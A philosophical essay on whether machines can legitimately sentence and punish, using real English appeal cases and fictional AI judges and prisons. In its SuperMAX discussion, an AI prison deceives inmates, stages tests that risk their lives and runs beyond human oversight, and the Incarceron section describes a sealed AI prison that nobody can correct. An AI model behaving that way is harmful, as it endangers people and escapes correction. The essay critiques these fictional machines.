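# Can a Machine Legitimately Judge and Punish People?

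## Punishment, value judgments and delegation

Automated judgment in criminal justice is the use of software to decide, or help decide, what should happen to people who break the law. Some of it is now routine. Courts in the United States consult programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again, and courts in two Malaysian states, Sabah and Sarawak, run a pilot in which a program suggests a range of sentences to the judge, according to *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026). Writers of fiction have imagined courts and prisons with no human judge. Whether a machine could legitimately replace a judge depends on what judging involves, so it helps to begin with an ordinary case in which one person sentenced another.

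### One sentence and its parts

On the evening of 18 January 2025, a crowd gathered beside the A52 between Nottingham and Derby to watch drivers race illegally. Rhys Courtney, who was 21, drove at 80 mph or more, lost control and hit the car in front. Its front-seat passenger needed surgery for a broken collarbone. Courtney pleaded guilty to causing serious injury by dangerous driving, and a judge in Nottingham sent him to prison for 18 months. Three Court of Appeal judges upheld the sentence in *R v Rhys Courtney* (2026).

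The judge first had to settle what happened. Courtney admitted speeding but claimed he had got caught up in the racing by accident. She held a hearing on that point alone and concluded, with the help of video footage, that he had joined in. Whether he raced is a question of fact, which has a correct answer even if it is hard to find.

English judges work from sentencing guidelines, which sort offences by how blameworthy the offender was and how much harm he did. Courtney's racing put him in the top category for blame, and the injury he caused brought the starting point to three years, with a range of two to four. The judge counted against him that he was carrying a passenger of his own, but gave him a good deal of credit for his youth, clean record, work history and remorse. He arrived at two years, then took off a quarter for the guilty plea.

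She still had to decide whether to suspend the sentence, which would have left him at liberty unless he reoffended or broke its conditions. She predicted that he was unlikely to reoffend and had realistic prospects of rehabilitation. Her only reason against suspension was that the offence was too serious for anything but immediate prison. The appeal judges agreed that its gravity "eclipsed" everything in favour of suspension, though they also said the judgment had not been easy.

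A value judgment is a judgment about what is good, bad, deserved or owed, as opposed to a judgment of fact or a prediction. The final step in Courtney's case, the judgment of desert, is entirely a value judgment. The earlier steps are only partly so, and some of the value judgments in them are hard to notice. Somebody decided that racing belongs in the top category and that three years should be the starting point, and a judge who looks up the figure adopts that decision. Somebody also has to choose which future offences a prediction should cover, and how much risk of them the public should accept before the rating changes from "low" to "high". Deciding how many months Courtney's remorse was worth is a value judgment too, because no fact about him settles the number.

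Two other English appeals involved men with the same 18-month sentence and the same low risk of reoffending, yet one went to prison and the other did not. The man who avoided prison, in the Court of Appeal's *R v David Ian Jode* (2025), had held an imitation gun to a woman's face and then struck her. The trial judge refused to suspend his sentence, mainly because he had missed two probation appointments. The appeal judges obtained the proper report that the trial judge had gone without, which rated his risk as low, and they suspended the sentence. A risk score could not have separated the two cases. The low rating mattered a great deal to Jode, but only because the judges thought that his offence, though serious, did not require immediate custody as punishment.

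In the Court of Appeal case *R v Kevin Wall* (2026), the disagreement was even closer to being purely about desert. Wall, who had 28 earlier convictions covering 76 offences, burgled two homes on one day. Nobody disputed the facts or the guideline category. The trial judge thought the two burglaries merited eight years before any discount for the guilty plea, and the appeal judges thought six. After the discount, these became six years and four and a half. The judges disagreed partly about how far a judge may go beyond the guideline range, which may be a point of law, but whether Wall's record was bad enough to justify leaving the range is again a question about what he deserved.

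### Punishment and penalty

A prison term and a parking fine are both unwelcome consequences of breaking a rule, but only the prison term condemns the offender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001, revised March 2026) describes punishment as something meant to be burdensome and condemnatory, imposed on a supposed offender for a supposed crime by a body that claims the authority to do so. To condemn offenders is to say publicly that what they did was wrong, and how wrong it was. A mere penalty doesn't do this. According to the debt-advice service National Debtline, a council's parking charge in Britain is not a criminal matter, and nobody can go to prison for failing to pay one. A driver who pays the charge has settled a bill, whereas Courtney's record will still carry the court's statement that he did something seriously wrong after he has served his time.

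The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* traces the distinction between punishments and penalties to a 1965 article by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who also counted demotions and failing grades as "nonpunitive penalties". The distinction is not perfectly clear, since a fine for parking in a disabled space does express resentment, as course notes from Pomona College point out. It depends on what the treatment means rather than how severe it is, so a small fine can be a punishment even though a ruinous charge may be only a penalty.

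Automating a punishment is different from automating a penalty. A camera that generates parking charges can make mistakes, so drivers need a way to contest the charges. A machine that sentences people to prison has the same problem, but it also condemns them, or appears to.

Many philosophers define punishment as hard treatment that "an appropriate authority" inflicts for wrongdoing, an older definition that Brown Coverdale and Wringe, in *Non-Paradigmatic Punishments*, trace to Hart, Benn and Flew. Under this definition, a machine with no right to punish cannot punish at all and can only hurt people. The Stanford wording is more useful because it requires only that the punisher claim authority, so a machine might punish someone without having the right to.

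### What punishment is for

Philosophers have given three main accounts of why anyone should punish, and a machine would need different abilities under each.

Consequentialists hold that punishment can be justified only by its good effects, chiefly reducing crime by deterring people, confining the dangerous or reforming offenders. A machine built on this view would have to estimate the chance of reoffending, how each possible sentence would change what the offender and other people do next, and whether a milder sentence would work as well. The standard objection is that such a calculation could favour jailing an innocent person. If the machine were designed only to maximise crime reduction, nothing in its objective would rule this out.

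Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve punishment in proportion to the wrong, whether or not the punishment does any further good. On this view, forecasts are almost irrelevant. The machine would have to measure how serious a wrong was and match a sentence to it, and the two courts in Wall's case disagreed on that step.

On the expressive account, which many philosophers treat as a branch of retributivism, punishment exists to convey the condemnation that the offender deserves. A machine that punishes would then have to be able to condemn, or at least to convey condemnation from someone who can. Critics ask why offenders must be imprisoned to convey this condemnation when reading out a conviction in court could convey it.

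Courts rarely choose between these accounts. The guideline on suspended sentences that the judges applied to Courtney and Jode lists both the risk of reoffending and the seriousness of the offence, and leaves the court to weigh them. Hart defended a principled mixture, in which good effects justify having punishment and desert limits who may suffer it and how much. A human judge can work with a loose mixture, case by case, but whoever builds a sentencing machine has to give it a punitive logic, meaning the rule or objective by which it decides whom to penalise, how severely and for how long. The builder can write that logic down or let a program infer it from past sentences. Inferring it is less neutral than it looks, because the program adopts whatever mixture past judges used, including their mistakes.

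### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means handing a decision to another agent or system while the authority for it stays with, or traces back to, whoever handed it over. It comes in degrees, and Courtney's case can illustrate four of them:

1. The machine advises. A program rates his risk as low and suggests two years, and the judge is free to ignore it.
2. A human always follows the machine. The judge still signs the order, but she signs whatever the program recommends.
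3. The machine decides. No judge signs anything, and prison staff act on the program's output.
4. The machine decides and carries out the penalty. The same system locks the door and works out when to open it.

Courts mostly use machines at the first degree, as advisers, and the advice often influences judges less than its supporters or critics assume. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, finds that risk assessments have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) discusses a study in which Virginia judges changed their sentencing when a risk tool was introduced, but relied on it less over time. The machine's role could still grow. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* reports that Chinese courts use software that drafts decisions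 in simple cases. A judge who approved every draft would have moved to the second degree, even if no one had announced the change.

Official statements tend to draw the line between the second degree and the third. The Ljubljana Statement, which the European Association of Judges and Administrative Judges presented in May 2025, says that AI "should never replace human judges". A judge who always follows the program has not formally been replaced. But if the worry is about who really makes the decision, her signature may make little difference.

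At any of the four degrees, a machine that holds part of the judgment may also hand pieces of it to other machines. In a case like Courtney's, one program might review the footage, another estimate the risk and a third propose the guideline category, while the program that the court appointed combines their answers. This is sub-delegation, in which someone or something passes on a decision that was delegated to it. Human officials have long faced legal limits on it. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points to a vast literature in administrative law on how to delegate decisions without losing accountability or legitimacy. It criticizes scholars for mostly asking how AI will change that law, and seldom what the law could teach about delegating to AI. If the value judgment in Courtney's case was the weight given to gravity, the court would need to know which program supplied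 that weight and who had allowed it to.

### Competence, capacity and authority

Arguments about machine judges often conflate three questions. One is whether the machine judges well. Researchers can test this most directly, at least for predictions, because they can check whether a released defendant offends again. Even then, *Man and machine* warns against inferring one result from another. A tool may predict reoffending without outperforming judges, and it may outperform judges on its own without improving their decisions when they use it for advice.

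No later event will reveal whether a sentence was deserved. In Wall's case, we know only that a higher court disagreed with a lower one about whether the right sentence was six years or four and a half. Jesper Ryberg, in *Punishment and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), imagines an algorithm that seems very good at setting sentences and asks how anyone could show that it does this better than a judge. He argues that penal ethics, as it stands, largely lacks the resources to answer. This undercuts the claim that human judges are better at sentencing as much as the claim that software is.

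A separate question is capacity, or whether the machine can judge at all. A pair of dice might come up with 18 months for Courtney, but nobody would say they had weighed his case. Software is more complex than dice, and human judges may be simpler than they look. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a 2001 study in which Dhami and Ayton accurately modeled British bail decisions using short decision trees with only a few cues. That finding bears on competence far more than on capacity, because a model can reproduce somebody's decisions without reproducing the reasons behind them.

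The remaining question is whether the machine has the authority, or right, to judge. Legitimacy is the right to make and enforce a decision, and a decision can lack it even when its content is correct. (Perceived legitimacy, which surveys and experiments measure, is only people's belief that a decision-maker has that right.) Suppose a neighbour of the injured passenger had watched the same footage, read the same guideline, reached the same 18 months, and then locked Courtney in a comfortable cellar for exactly as long as the prison would have held him. The neighbour's sentence would be as accurate as the court's, but he would have committed kidnapping.

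The legal philosopher Alon Harel builds a theory on such cases in *Why Only the State May Inflict Criminal Sanctions* (2008). He rejects the idea that states punish merely because they are more likely to judge correctly what offenders deserve, which would allow any more accurate punisher to take over. He argues that a private punisher acts on her own judgment of what the crime deserves, not on the state's. Malcolm Thorburn, in *Judgment, Communication, and Coercion*, accepts Harel's conclusion but not all of his reasoning. In Thorburn's view, anyone may judge that Courtney did wrong and tell him so, but the neighbour may not express that judgment by locking him up. If Thorburn is right, a machine's output needs the most justification when it leads to force, and a program that only stated an opinion about what someone deserves would need no special authority.

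Some philosophers deny that only the state may punish. *On the State's Exclusive Right to Punish* (2022) explains that Locke thought every person has a natural right to punish any wrongdoer, while Douglas Husak defends a narrower right to impose stigmatising deprivations on those who wrong us. Husak's right might extend to the injured passenger, but not to her neighbour or to a machine that nobody has wronged. *Consequences Matter More*, a reply to Harel, argues that even if only public employees can truly punish, a society might get better results from a private substitute and reasonably prefer it.

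The cellar example shows that accuracy does not confer a right to punish, so a flawless record would not by itself entitle a program to sentence anyone. It does not show that a machine could never have that right, because the neighbour lacks it only for want of an appointment, and a legislature could appoint a machine. Whether that would be enough depends partly on whether the machine can judge, since a state that hands its judgment to something unable to judge may not have delegated it at all.

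## SuperMAX: a fictional prison that decides who is cured

*SuperMAX*, a 2023 short story by Daniel H. Wilson in Uncanny Magazine, is set in a prison run by an artificial intelligence whose workings the human staff no longer understand. The AI picks the inmates, designs their treatment, decides when they are cured and shoots them if they try to leave before then. Wilson, a novelist with a doctorate in robotics, tells most of the story through Grayhorse, a researcher who helped design the AI and later enters the prison as an inmate.

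A story can show what people would have to accept if a prison like SuperMAX worked, but it is not evidence that one would work, because the author decides who gets better. In *Alienating Punishment*, Wetzel (2014) argues that science fiction makes the prison strange so that readers can examine an institution they normally take for granted. In several of the stories Wetzel discusses, the prison fails at its purpose, but SuperMAX mostly succeeds, so an objection to it can't rest on malfunction alone.

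### From the gate to the release chime

Grayhorse confesses at the prison fence to killing his thirteen-year-old son. He isn't in custody and no court has convicted him, but the gates open and let him in twenty minutes before the guard's shift starts. The guard tells his supervisor that the decision was automated, with no human involved. The supervisor says that even the warden and the governor no longer know how the prison picks its candidates. The choice was supposed to depend on what a criminal costs if he stays in an ordinary prison, what it costs to rehabilitate him, and what it costs if he dies inside.

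The confession is false in the ordinary sense, because Grayhorse's son killed himself, though Grayhorse holds himself responsible. In Courtney's case, the judge held a hearing over a single disputed fact before she passed sentence. SuperMAX either accepted a false confession or, since its data include a recording of the boy's whole life, had the truth on file and locked Grayhorse up anyway. The second seems more likely, and it would mean that a person doesn't have to be guilty to be imprisoned there.

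At the intake desk, a robot with a screen for a face reads out three conditions, and Grayhorse agrees to each aloud:

1. His stay replaces any prison term he is serving and may be of "arbitrary length". Nobody can prosecute him for offences he committed before it or commits during it. If he tries to leave the perimeter, the prison will use lethal force.
2. The prison may collect all his personal information and use it in any form of psychological or physical therapy, including life-or-death encounters with other inmates.
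3. The prison may use him to help other inmates recover, even if this disables, disfigures or kills him.

Staff and inmates call a person used in the third way a "stepladder". The immunity in the first condition makes a stepladder's position worse than it looks. No court can try an inmate for killing another, so everyone who enters gives up the protection of the criminal law as well as their freedom.

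Release depends on a computed probability of rehabilitation, which the prison keeps secret. When the figure is high enough, a square of ceiling turns green and a chime sounds. Grayhorse uses an old programmers' code to open one robot's display and finds that nobody in his group of four scores above 5%. His own score later reaches 95%, which still doesn't free him. Uncanny Magazine prints the figure in his final report as "> 0.99999%", which is literally about 1%, though Wilson presumably meant a probability close to one.

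The prison uses that number to decide both who goes free and whose life to risk. For release, the number has to measure how much an inmate has already changed, but for deciding who is worth protecting, it has to predict whether he ever will. An inmate could be far from cured but easy to cure, and a single probability can't express both facts.

The release threshold also contains a value judgment. If the scores are accurate and measure present change, then ninety-five of every hundred inmates held with a score of 95% are ready to leave. Whoever or whatever set the threshold decided that it was fair to hold those ninety-five to avoid freeing the other five.

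The machine seems to suspend its fixed perimeter rule when a treatment requires it. Grayhorse watches from a window as automated guns kill an old man walking across the lawn, without anyone asking him where he thinks he is going. But when Tyrell, a convicted murderer in Grayhorse's group, goes a little way past the wall while thinking about ending his life, the guns don't fire. He comes back with a starving puppy, which the prison had evidently planted for him to find.

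Human oversight comes after people have died, when it can no longer help them. Each week a self-driving morgue truck takes the dead to a crematorium, and the supervisor signs for them with one finger. On the morning Grayhorse arrives there are three bodies, which the guard calls a light week: a man shot while walking away, a stepladder who died of a heart attack, and another stepladder who was torn to pieces.

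### A judgment spread over many machines

The puppy is a robot. About a week after Tyrell finds it, he comes upon another inmate, Delmar, trying to hide its bloody body in a pillowcase. Delmar had complained about the dog, but he swears he didn't kill it. Tyrell stands over him with clenched fists, then walks away and sits down to grieve. The ceiling above him turns green. The prison had set up a situation that gave Tyrell, a violent man, a strong reason to attack someone, and it freed him because he didn't.

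The fourth member of the group, Rachel, may also be a machine. She knows her way around the hidden parts of the building, and she tells Grayhorse the two released men owe their freedom to him. He suspects she is treating him. When he asks whether the prison can make people the way it makes dogs, she only smiles. Later he demands to see the control room, and a red door appears in a wall. A robot behind it displays the face of his dead son, which the prison built from the boy's recorded life, and tells him he is forgiven. The control room is a stage set, and the prison melts it down for reuse after he leaves.

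It is unclear how many judges SuperMAX has. If the robots, the dog and the guns each made their own decisions, this would be sub-delegation. But a robot tells Grayhorse that they are all part of the facility, which suggests one decision-maker with many instruments. Either way, the inmates are at a disadvantage. Courtney knew who the judge was and could direct his evidence and remorse to her, whereas Grayhorse may have been sharing a bunkroom with his judge for weeks and cannot find out which of his remarks counted.

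### The price of a stepladder

Wilson gives no formula for choosing stepladders, but an example with invented numbers can show what any formula would have to include. Suppose the prison considers a test like the one with the puppy. Without the test, Tyrell has a 5% chance of ever being released and Delmar has a 1% chance. The test would raise Tyrell's chance to 60% but create a 20% risk that he kills Delmar.

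Without the test, the expected number of releases is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. With the test, Delmar keeps his 1% chance only if he survives, so the expected number is 0.60 + (0.80 × 0.01) = 0.608. The test adds 0.548 expected releases and 0.2 expected deaths, or 2.74 extra releases per death. A machine that maximises releases minus a penalty for each death will run the test unless that penalty is greater than about 2.74 releases. Across 100 such pairs of inmates, testing would lead to about 61 releases instead of 6, and about 20 people would die.

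The result depends on who is in Delmar's position. The table uses the same invented test throughout and varies only the prospects of the person at risk.

| Chance of release for the person at risk | Expected releases without the test | Expected releases with the test | Weight on a death at which the test stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.608 | 2.74 |
| 95% | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.80 |
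| 1%, rising to 30% if he survives | 0.06 | 0.84 | 3.90 |

If the machine counted every death as two lost releases, it would risk the man with a 1% chance of being cured and spare the man with a 95% chance. The formula penalises every death equally, yet it protects people who are likely to be cured at the expense of those who aren't. This matches the story, in which a robot refuses Grayhorse's request to be a stepladder and shows him his score of 95%.

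Better predictions would improve every probability in this calculation, but they would not determine how many releases a death is worth. That weight is the value judgment, and someone has to set it. A programmer who leaves it out has set it at zero, and the machine would then count a death only as a lost chance of release. If the prison instead follows the supervisor's account and counts only money, a death could appear as a saving, because the prison would no longer pay to keep the inmate.

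Some people think it is simply wrong to risk killing one inmate to cure another. They can't express this by giving death a very large weight. An infinite weight would forbid anything with the slightest risk of death, including a useful drug with rare fatal side effects that an inmate wants for himself. They need a separate rule about whose benefit the risk serves, and the designers would have to build it in before the machine compares totals.

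### Consent from people who are already in prison

The prison's best-documented defence is that everyone consented. Most inmates, though, consented while facing an ordinary prison term, and whether this invalidates their consent depends on what counts as coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* mentions one view, that coercing someone involves threatening to make her worse off than she would be without any dealings with you. On that view, SuperMAX does not coerce anyone at intake, because a prisoner who refuses continues serving his sentence.

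This works only if the prison and the sentencing court are separate parties. If the same state imposes the prison term and offers the way out, whether its offer is a threat depends partly on whether the original sentence was just. A prisoner who deserves ten years gains an option when the state offers him SuperMAX instead. But if the state had lengthened sentences or let ordinary prisons decay to fill SuperMAX with volunteers, its offer would be a threat.

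Even consent given without threats can also be insufficient. The encyclopedia article describes a rich person who offers to pay for a poor mother's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the bargain and he doesn't threaten her, but some philosophers think he is still merely using her. The worse an inmate's existing sentence is, the more his position resembles hers.

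In *Science of Right* (Global Grey edition), Immanuel Kant considers a bargain very like the one at SuperMAX. Doctors offer a condemned man his life if he submits to dangerous experiments and survives them. Kant says a court would reject the proposal with scorn, however useful the results, because justice stops being justice when someone trades it for anything else. Hastie, who translated the work as *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, dates it to 1796.

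Kant denies that anyone can validly sell unlimited service by contract. A master who may use a servant's powers at will could exhaust them and drive the servant to despair and death, so the servant would in effect have given himself away as property. A valid contract must define the kind and quantity of work. SuperMAX's conditions define neither, since the stay has no fixed length and the therapy can take any form. Kant did allow courts to reduce criminals to a kind of slavery, but he wrote that even then the owner could not dispose of their "life and members". SuperMAX claims the right to do so in its third condition.

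Kant, who made these arguments, also thought that every murderer must die, so he would have executed Tyrell, whom SuperMAX sets free. A condemned man might prefer the experiments to certain death, and it isn't obvious that a court respects him more by refusing to allow them. This objection is weaker against Kant's point about contracts than against his point about bartering justice, because the point about contracts rests on what unlimited power does to the person who signs. SuperMAX's inmates can refuse at the desk, but once they agree they can't withdraw, whatever the treatment turns out to be.

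Grayhorse's consent is the freest in the story. He has no sentence to escape, and he understands the system well enough to translate each condition as he hears it, including the one under which he may die for someone else's benefit. He agrees because he believes he deserves to die. When he later asks the prison to act on that agreement, it refuses, which shows that his consent gave him no say in how the prison used his permission. There are good reasons to refuse a grieving man who wants to be killed, but the reason the robot gives is his score.

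### Using one inmate to cure another

Kant's Formula of Humanity forbids treating people merely as means. *Never Merely as a Means* points out that this does not forbid all use of people. Group therapy, for example, depends on members being useful to one another. It is hard to say what separates ordinary use from the forbidden kind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several proposals, and Delmar's treatment fails most of them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill proposes that people cannot consent to being used if they cannot stop it by refusing. Delmar pleads with Tyrell, but nothing he could say to the prison would have called off the test. Another proposal is that a person cannot share a goal if pursuing it would defeat other goals he won't give up. Delmar badly wants to leave alive, so he can hardly share the goal of using him to test Tyrell's temper.

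Pauline Kleingeld's account of the rule requires genuine consent to being used in a particular way. This makes it harder to defend the prison on the grounds that Delmar accepted the third condition when he arrived, because that condition doesn't specify how he will be used. It lists the injuries that might result and leaves everything else to the machine.

*Notes to Treating Persons as Means* (Kerstein, 2023) describes the idea behind a better defence of stepladders. Ronald Green has proposed that we use people merely as means only when we use them in ways they could not impartially accept. Some might say that a healthy person could impartially accept dying so that five others live. Suppose an inmate is equally likely to be in Tyrell's place or Delmar's and doesn't know which. On the invented numbers above, a policy of testing raises his chance of release from 3% to about 30% and gives him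 a 10% chance of being killed. Someone who otherwise expects to die in prison might well accept that policy.

But inmates at SuperMAX do not all have the same chance of getting each role. The machine assigns roles by score and keeps the scores secret, so the inmate with the worst prospects accepts a gamble without knowing that the odds are against him. A lottery would fit Green's test much better, but it would produce fewer releases, and the machine is built to maximise them.

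The test with the puppy also seems to help Delmar. Shaken by how close he came to dying for somebody else's cure, he admits that he may have been "stuck in neutral" and unwilling to change. Minutes later the ceiling turns green for him too, although he had the lowest score in the group. Wilson leaves open whether the prison planned this. If it did, the danger was partly Delmar's own treatment, and his case is closer to the third row of the table than to the first. It would also be fairer to say that the prison used him, but not *merely* as a means. In either case, if Tyrell had lost his temper, he would have killed a man who was within minutes of release, and the records would have seemed to confirm the machine's low estimate of Delmar's prospects.

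Not every philosopher accepts Kant's view that the rule has no exceptions. According to the encyclopedia article, some consider it permissible to use one person, without giving him a chance to refuse, to save a million people from a nuclear attack. Anyone who agrees has to say how much good is enough to justify an exception. Tyrell's release is worth a great deal, but far less than a million lives, and an ordinary prison could have kept holding him without endangering Delmar.

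### Cure by deception

Telling Tyrell about the test would have ruined it, so the prison has a standing reason to deceive its inmates. That deception weakens whatever consent they gave. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a repairer lies to a customer about what is wrong with a refrigerator and gets permission for an expensive repair. The customer has no real chance to refuse because he doesn't know what the repairer is doing to him. SuperMAX's second condition covers "any and all forms" of therapy, which might include lies, but none of the three conditions mentions deception.

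The article also suggests that lying to a relative to keep a surprise party secret may be acceptable because the relative would share the lie's purpose. Tyrell's case is fairly similar. He wants to be released, and when he realises what has happened, he says "Consider me tricked" and calls the outcome a blessing.

Grayhorse doesn't fit it. He came to SuperMAX to die, and the prison deceives him to make him want to live. He may share that aim by the end, and most people would be glad if he did. But his recovery seems to depend on believing that some part of his son was in the machine and spoke to him. The narrator tells the reader that this belief is false, and that the prison worked out which words Grayhorse needed to hear and whose face he needed to hear them from. (A later case covers whether anyone can forgive on behalf of the dead.) If Grayhorse ever learned how the prison made the control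 room, his recovery might not last, and his score doesn't measure that risk.

Deception also makes the prison's own measurements harder to interpret. Tyrell's restraint was good evidence because he thought the dog was real. Once inmates learn that any event may be staged, a calm response could show that someone has changed or only that he has guessed the event is staged. Rachel already tells newcomers that anything they come across is there because the machine wants them to see it. To keep its tests informative, the prison would have to invent deceptions that inmates won't notice even when they expect to be deceived.

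### Sentences with no end date

Rachel says that any of them could be released that day, or never. C. S. Lewis objected to such sentences in an essay on what he called the Humanitarian theory of punishment, which treats offenders as patients. According to *C. S. Lewis and the Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, he argued that the theory moves sentencing from jurists, whom the public is entitled to criticise, to technical experts whose sciences do not include the concepts of rights or justice. The theory also replaces a definite sentence, which reflects the community's view of what the offender deserves, with an indefinite one that ends when the experts say so.

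Indefinite confinement already happens without machines. Public Discourse (2017) applies Lewis's argument to American laws on the commitment of "sexually violent predators", under which states confine men on the advice of an expert, usually a psychologist, rather than because they deserve it. But a psychologist can be asked to explain an opinion, and another psychologist can dispute it. A machine removes these checks. At SuperMAX, even the supervisor can't find out why Grayhorse was admitted.

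Kant gives a different reason to care about who decides. He says that only the people can properly judge one of their own, through representatives such as a jury (Global Grey edition). Many courts sit without juries, so a society could reject this as too strict and still want some person to be answerable for keeping a prisoner another year.

SuperMAX sentences have no end date because the machine doesn't take into account what people deserve. When the group sees its scores, Rachel says they are meaningless unless one knows what each person did. She asks how Tyrell's killing can be compared with Delmar's fraud, which led to people's deaths less directly. The machine doesn't compare the crimes. It frees the murderer first because he changed first, and someone who stole a bicycle could die there of old age if he never changed. Courtney's judges based his sentence on what he had done, whereas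 SuperMAX might have released a low-risk offender like him on the first day.

Some people will think that SuperMAX is right to drop desert. A consequentialist has no reason to keep a reformed murderer locked up unless his release would make others less afraid to kill, or would cause some other harm. But dropping desert also removes the limit that Hart wanted it to place on punishment, so the prison's logic sets no maximum stay, even for a minor offence.

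### Three people leave changed

The prison does help these inmates, which nobody else had managed to do. Tyrell, a killer with what the others call anger issues, holds back from violence when it is most tempting, and says that until then his life had felt like "no choice". Delmar finally doubts his own excuses before he leaves. Grayhorse, who arrived hoping to die, is humming when he walks out. The machine doesn't treat any of them as beyond help, and it makes a different treatment for each, which few real prisons could afford to do.

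None of this shows that the prison does more good than harm. We see three successes because Wilson follows the people in one group, while the dead appear as a list on a tablet and a body on the lawn. Nobody in the story compares SuperMAX with an ordinary prison or checks on the released inmates a year later. The only measure of the cure comes from the machine that carried it out, whereas researchers can compare real release scores with later offences. Even a perfect record of cures would not explain how much weight a death is given against them.

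Grayhorse's other argument concerns the machine's right to judge rather than its results. He tells the group he trusts it because it "knows what it's like to be a person" and to suffer, having learned from his son's whole life. Tyrell, who has worked with livestock, thinks it is a sorting machine with no heart or mind. Philosophers have argued over whether a judge must be able to suffer, but Grayhorse's argument has problems even if the answer is yes. A recording of a life may help a machine predict what people will do without giving it any experience of living. His son's data are also less central than he believes, since they are stored with the files of about ten thousand other people. And even if the machine understood Tyrell well, that would not give it a right to confine him, just as an accurate sentence did not give the neighbour a right to lock Courtney in a cellar.

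The machine learned about people from recordings of Grayhorse's son, and the way Grayhorse made them counts against the argument. He put sensors on the boy in infancy, and his career came to depend on the data. At six the boy begged to take the sensors off because other children had begun to notice the lump behind his ear, but Grayhorse refused. He kept them on the boy through school, where they made him an outcast, and through a divorce in which Grayhorse used the footage to stop the boy's mother from taking custody.

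## Four other fictional machines that judge people

SuperMAX has no trial, appeal, fixed sentence or identifiable judge, so a reader who objects to it may struggle to say which absence matters most. Four other works make this easier, because each mainly lacks one thing that a legitimate judge seems to need. In Catherine Fisher's novel *Incarceron*, nobody can correct the judge. In Walter Mosley's story "Little Brother", the court inspects the accused man's brain. In the film *Mercy*, the accused must prove his innocence. In the anime series *Psycho-Pass*, people are penalised for what they may do later, as decided by a judge whose make-up is secret.

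Lawyers have long turned to novels to understand the law. *Science Fiction and the Law* (Contreras, 2022) quotes an older claim that only novels give the "deepest sense" of the reality of such things as the delays of the old Court of Chancery, with Dickens's *Bleak House* as the guide. Dickens wrote about a real court, so his readers could compare his account with it. We can't do that with an invented court, which, like SuperMAX, is no evidence of how real systems behave. It can show only that a condition matters to us, because we mind when an author removes it. Even that reaction can mislead, because authors like to put a sympathetic innocent person on trial, which makes any reader want the court to fail. It helps to imagine the same procedure applied to someone guilty.

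### *Incarceron*: a judge nobody can correct

In *Incarceron* (2007), an artificial intelligence called Incarceron runs a prison so large that it contains villages and forests. Scholars called the Sapienti built the prison to hold all the world's criminals, reform them and turn them into a perfect society with free education and health care. Seventy Sapienti went in with the prisoners. The builders then sealed the prison so that nothing could disturb the experiment, and left a Warden to oversee it.

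The experiment failed. The worst traits of the people inside gradually corrupted the prison, which now watches them through glowing red lights and punishes and kills them daily. Successive Wardens have told the outside world, the Realm, that the experiment is a success. A king has banned progress and trapped the Realm in the seventeenth century, which makes it harder for the remaining Sapienti to do anything about the prison.

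If the Realm has only delegated its judgment to the prison, it should still be able to take that judgment back. To do so, it would have to know that something had gone wrong and be able to intervene. The Realm doesn't know because the Wardens lie about the prison, and it has few ways to intervene because the prison is sealed and science is banned. People in the Realm may seem to accept the prison, but they have accepted it only as the Wardens falsely describe it.

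There was some sense in sealing the prison, because every judge needs some protection from those who appointed her. A government that could switch off a judge whenever it disliked a verdict would in effect be deciding the cases itself. Revocability therefore can't mean that the appointing authority may step in at will. Human courts handle this by separating the power to correct a decision from the power to remove the judge. Appeal judges suspended Jode's sentence without anyone having to dismiss the trial judge. Incarceron's makers kept neither power. Machines should arguably also be easier to remove than human judges, because a faulty program may repeat its mistake in every court that uses it, while a bad human judge affects only her own cases.

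Incarceron also changed after its makers approved it. Any authority they had to set up a teacher and protector hardly covers the jailer it became. If a judging system keeps changing in response to the people it holds, it needs new approval as it changes, from someone who has accurate information and can refuse.

Fisher provides a way out, a crystal key made by the first prisoner, who died before he could use it. The key lets one person leave but corrects nothing for the other inmates. One of them, Gildas, is imprisoned because he descends from the Sapienti who entered on the opening day. Nobody ever sentenced him, and he has no court to appeal to.

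### "Little Brother": a court that reads the accused

In Mosley's "Little Brother" (2001), Frendon Blythe stands trial for murdering a police officer and assaulting the officer's partner. He can afford neither a lawyer nor a judge, which suggests that richer defendants still get a human judge. His case goes to Sacramento's new, almost fully automated justice system. A plastic tube runs from an automated guard into the base of his skull, which lets the court examine the contents of his brain and its physical state. The judge's program contains the minds of 10,000 legal experts. A murder charge leads automatically to death, and the system does not allow the plea that a killing was justified. According to Bookreporter's review of *Futureland*, the collection in which it appeared, the story is centrally about what makes a trial fair.

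If the only purpose of a hearing is to give the judge facts, the tube may be an improvement. A machine that could read Courtney's memory might have determined within minutes whether he joined the race by accident, without relying on his honesty.

But a hearing also lets the accused argue about what the facts should count for. Suppose Blythe killed the officer because he thought the officer was about to kill him. The court could find in his brain both the fear and the belief that he was justified, then record that belief as another fact about him without deciding whether he was right. A judge who hears a defendant make the same argument has to accept or reject it, and a higher court can examine her reasons. Better access to Blythe's brain doesn't fix this, because he needs to challenge a rule of the court rather than a fact about himself.

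The tube also takes away Blythe's choice of what to say. He can't stay silent, or explain an ugly thought before anyone else interprets it, as a defendant at an ordinary trial can. He has no comparable view of the court's workings.

Even if he did murder the officer and the court's reading proves it, most people would want him to have a chance to speak before the court kills him, though nothing he said could change the finding. This may be partly habit, but it also fits the expressive account of punishment, on which sentencing an offender is a way of telling him that he did wrong. It is odd to tell somebody he did wrong while treating him throughout as a piece of evidence.

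Arguably, Mosley's court does listen in the end. Nisi Shawl (2017), in *Expanded Course in the History of Black Science Fiction*, reports that the defendant's legal manoeuvres permanently change the judicial software, so his arguments achieve something that access to his brain did not. It is less clear that this amounts to a hearing. Publishers Weekly calls the computer justice system "easily befuddled", and a judge that a clever speaker can confuse is responding to his words without weighing his reasons. A less clever defendant would get nothing from such a court, though human juries have this weakness too. Mosley needed a court that Blythe could try to outwit, so its gullibility doesn't show how easily anyone could fool a real program.

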